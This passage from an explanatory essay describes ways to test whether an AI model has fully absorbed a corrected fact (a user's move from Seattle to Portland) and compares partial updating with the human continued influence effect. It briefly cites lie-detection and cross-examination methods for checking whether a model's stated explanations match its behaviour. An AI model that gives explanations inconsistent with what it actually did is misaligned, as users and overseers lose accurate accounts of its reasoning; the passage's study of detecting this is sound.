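- Ask for a consequence. "Which light-rail system could Dana take to work?" has the answer MAX in Portland and Link in Seattle. Neither name is in the message, so the assistant can't answer by copying. *LM vs LM* gives some support for this kind of question. ChatGPT more often broke a claim into logical steps when it examined another model, which may be why it caught more errors than GPT-3, though rephrasing the claim was also common.
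- Ask for the complement. In one copy of the conversation, ask how likely it is that Dana lives in Portland, and in another, how likely it is that she lives anywhere else. Answers of 95% and 40% would show that something is wrong, though not that the message caused it. Asking both in the same conversation would let the assistant subtract one answer from 100.
- Ask for the task itself. Request Monday's plan and check where it starts, which roads it uses and when Dana has to leave, instead of asking whether the plan will change. A plan that starts in Portland but keeps the old 7:30 departure has updated only part of the way.
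- Ask in a fresh conversation with the fact restated. "Dana moved from Seattle to Portland in May and works downtown. Plan Monday's commute." If this plan is right and the one from the long conversation is wrong, the assistant can make the inference but didn't find or use the message. If both are wrong, it probably can't make the inference.

Mentioning the old address when restating the fact may help, if models resemble people in this respect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that a retracted claim influenced readers less when the text explicitly reminded them of it.

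The order of the checks matters when diagnosing a fault, because a question that mentions Portland may lead the assistant to correct the plan it writes next. A user who just wants a good plan can use this effect by restating the fact in the request. Pacchiardi and colleagues avoided it by returning to the same point in the conversation before each question. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) also uses follow-up questions, to check whether a model's explanation of an answer fits its other behavior. The same method would work on an assistant that cited Dana's move to explain its plan.

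### People also update unevenly

It may seem unfair to fault language models for partial updating, since people do something similar and are not usually accused of lying. Psychologists call the human version the continued influence effect. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a study by Johnson and Seifert in which people read that carelessly stored materials had caused a warehouse fire, and then read a retraction. They acknowledged the retraction but continued to rely on the old cause when answering questions about the fire. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this happens even when people demonstrably remember the correction.

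Experiments on correcting misinformation usually include a group of people who never read the false claim. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that corrections typically reduce people's reliance on a false claim, but often not to the level of this group. Tests of language models could use the same comparison to find out how many wrong answers come from the outdated fact rather than other causes.

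Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep relying on a claim after it is retracted, and both resemble explanations for partial updates in language models. One is that people build a mental picture of an event and don't fully revise it after the retraction. The other is that they remember both the claim and the retraction, but only the claim comes to mind when they make a judgment.

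Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested these explanations on 435 people in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Participants read that a company had dumped toxic chemicals and forced a waterworks to close, and then read a retraction. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned the source before reading the statement, and others only afterwards. The source's credibility affected later judgments only when people knew it beforehand. If the effect arose purely when people recalled the statements, learning the source afterwards should have mattered too, since everyone knew the sources by the time they made their judgments. The error therefore seems to occur at least partly while people are reading the correction.

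Language models may go wrong at a different point. The attention measurements from STALE suggested that the Qwen models did not reconcile old and new facts until a question arrived. A model with the whole conversation in its context also has the exact words of both messages, whereas a person has only a memory of them.

The human experiments also pose a harder problem than Dana's move does, because withdrawing the cause of a fire leaves a gap in the story, and people may prefer a discredited explanation to none. The message about Dana leaves no such gap because it supplies a new address. Hey and colleagues note that the effect is weaker when the correction supplies another cause, though it often persists. The evidence is mixed on whether retracted claims continue to affect impressions of people. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that they may do so only when they fit the other information about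 the person.

Language models can also update too much after an explicit retraction. The models that Park and colleagues tested often gave up conclusions that still had good support, whereas people tend to keep relying on the retracted claim.

The comparison with people is a good reason not to treat every contradiction as a lie, but a much weaker reason to trust an assistant like a colleague. Someone who has worked with people for years has a rough idea of what a colleague is likely to forget after hearing that Dana has moved. That experience is less useful if language models make different mistakes.
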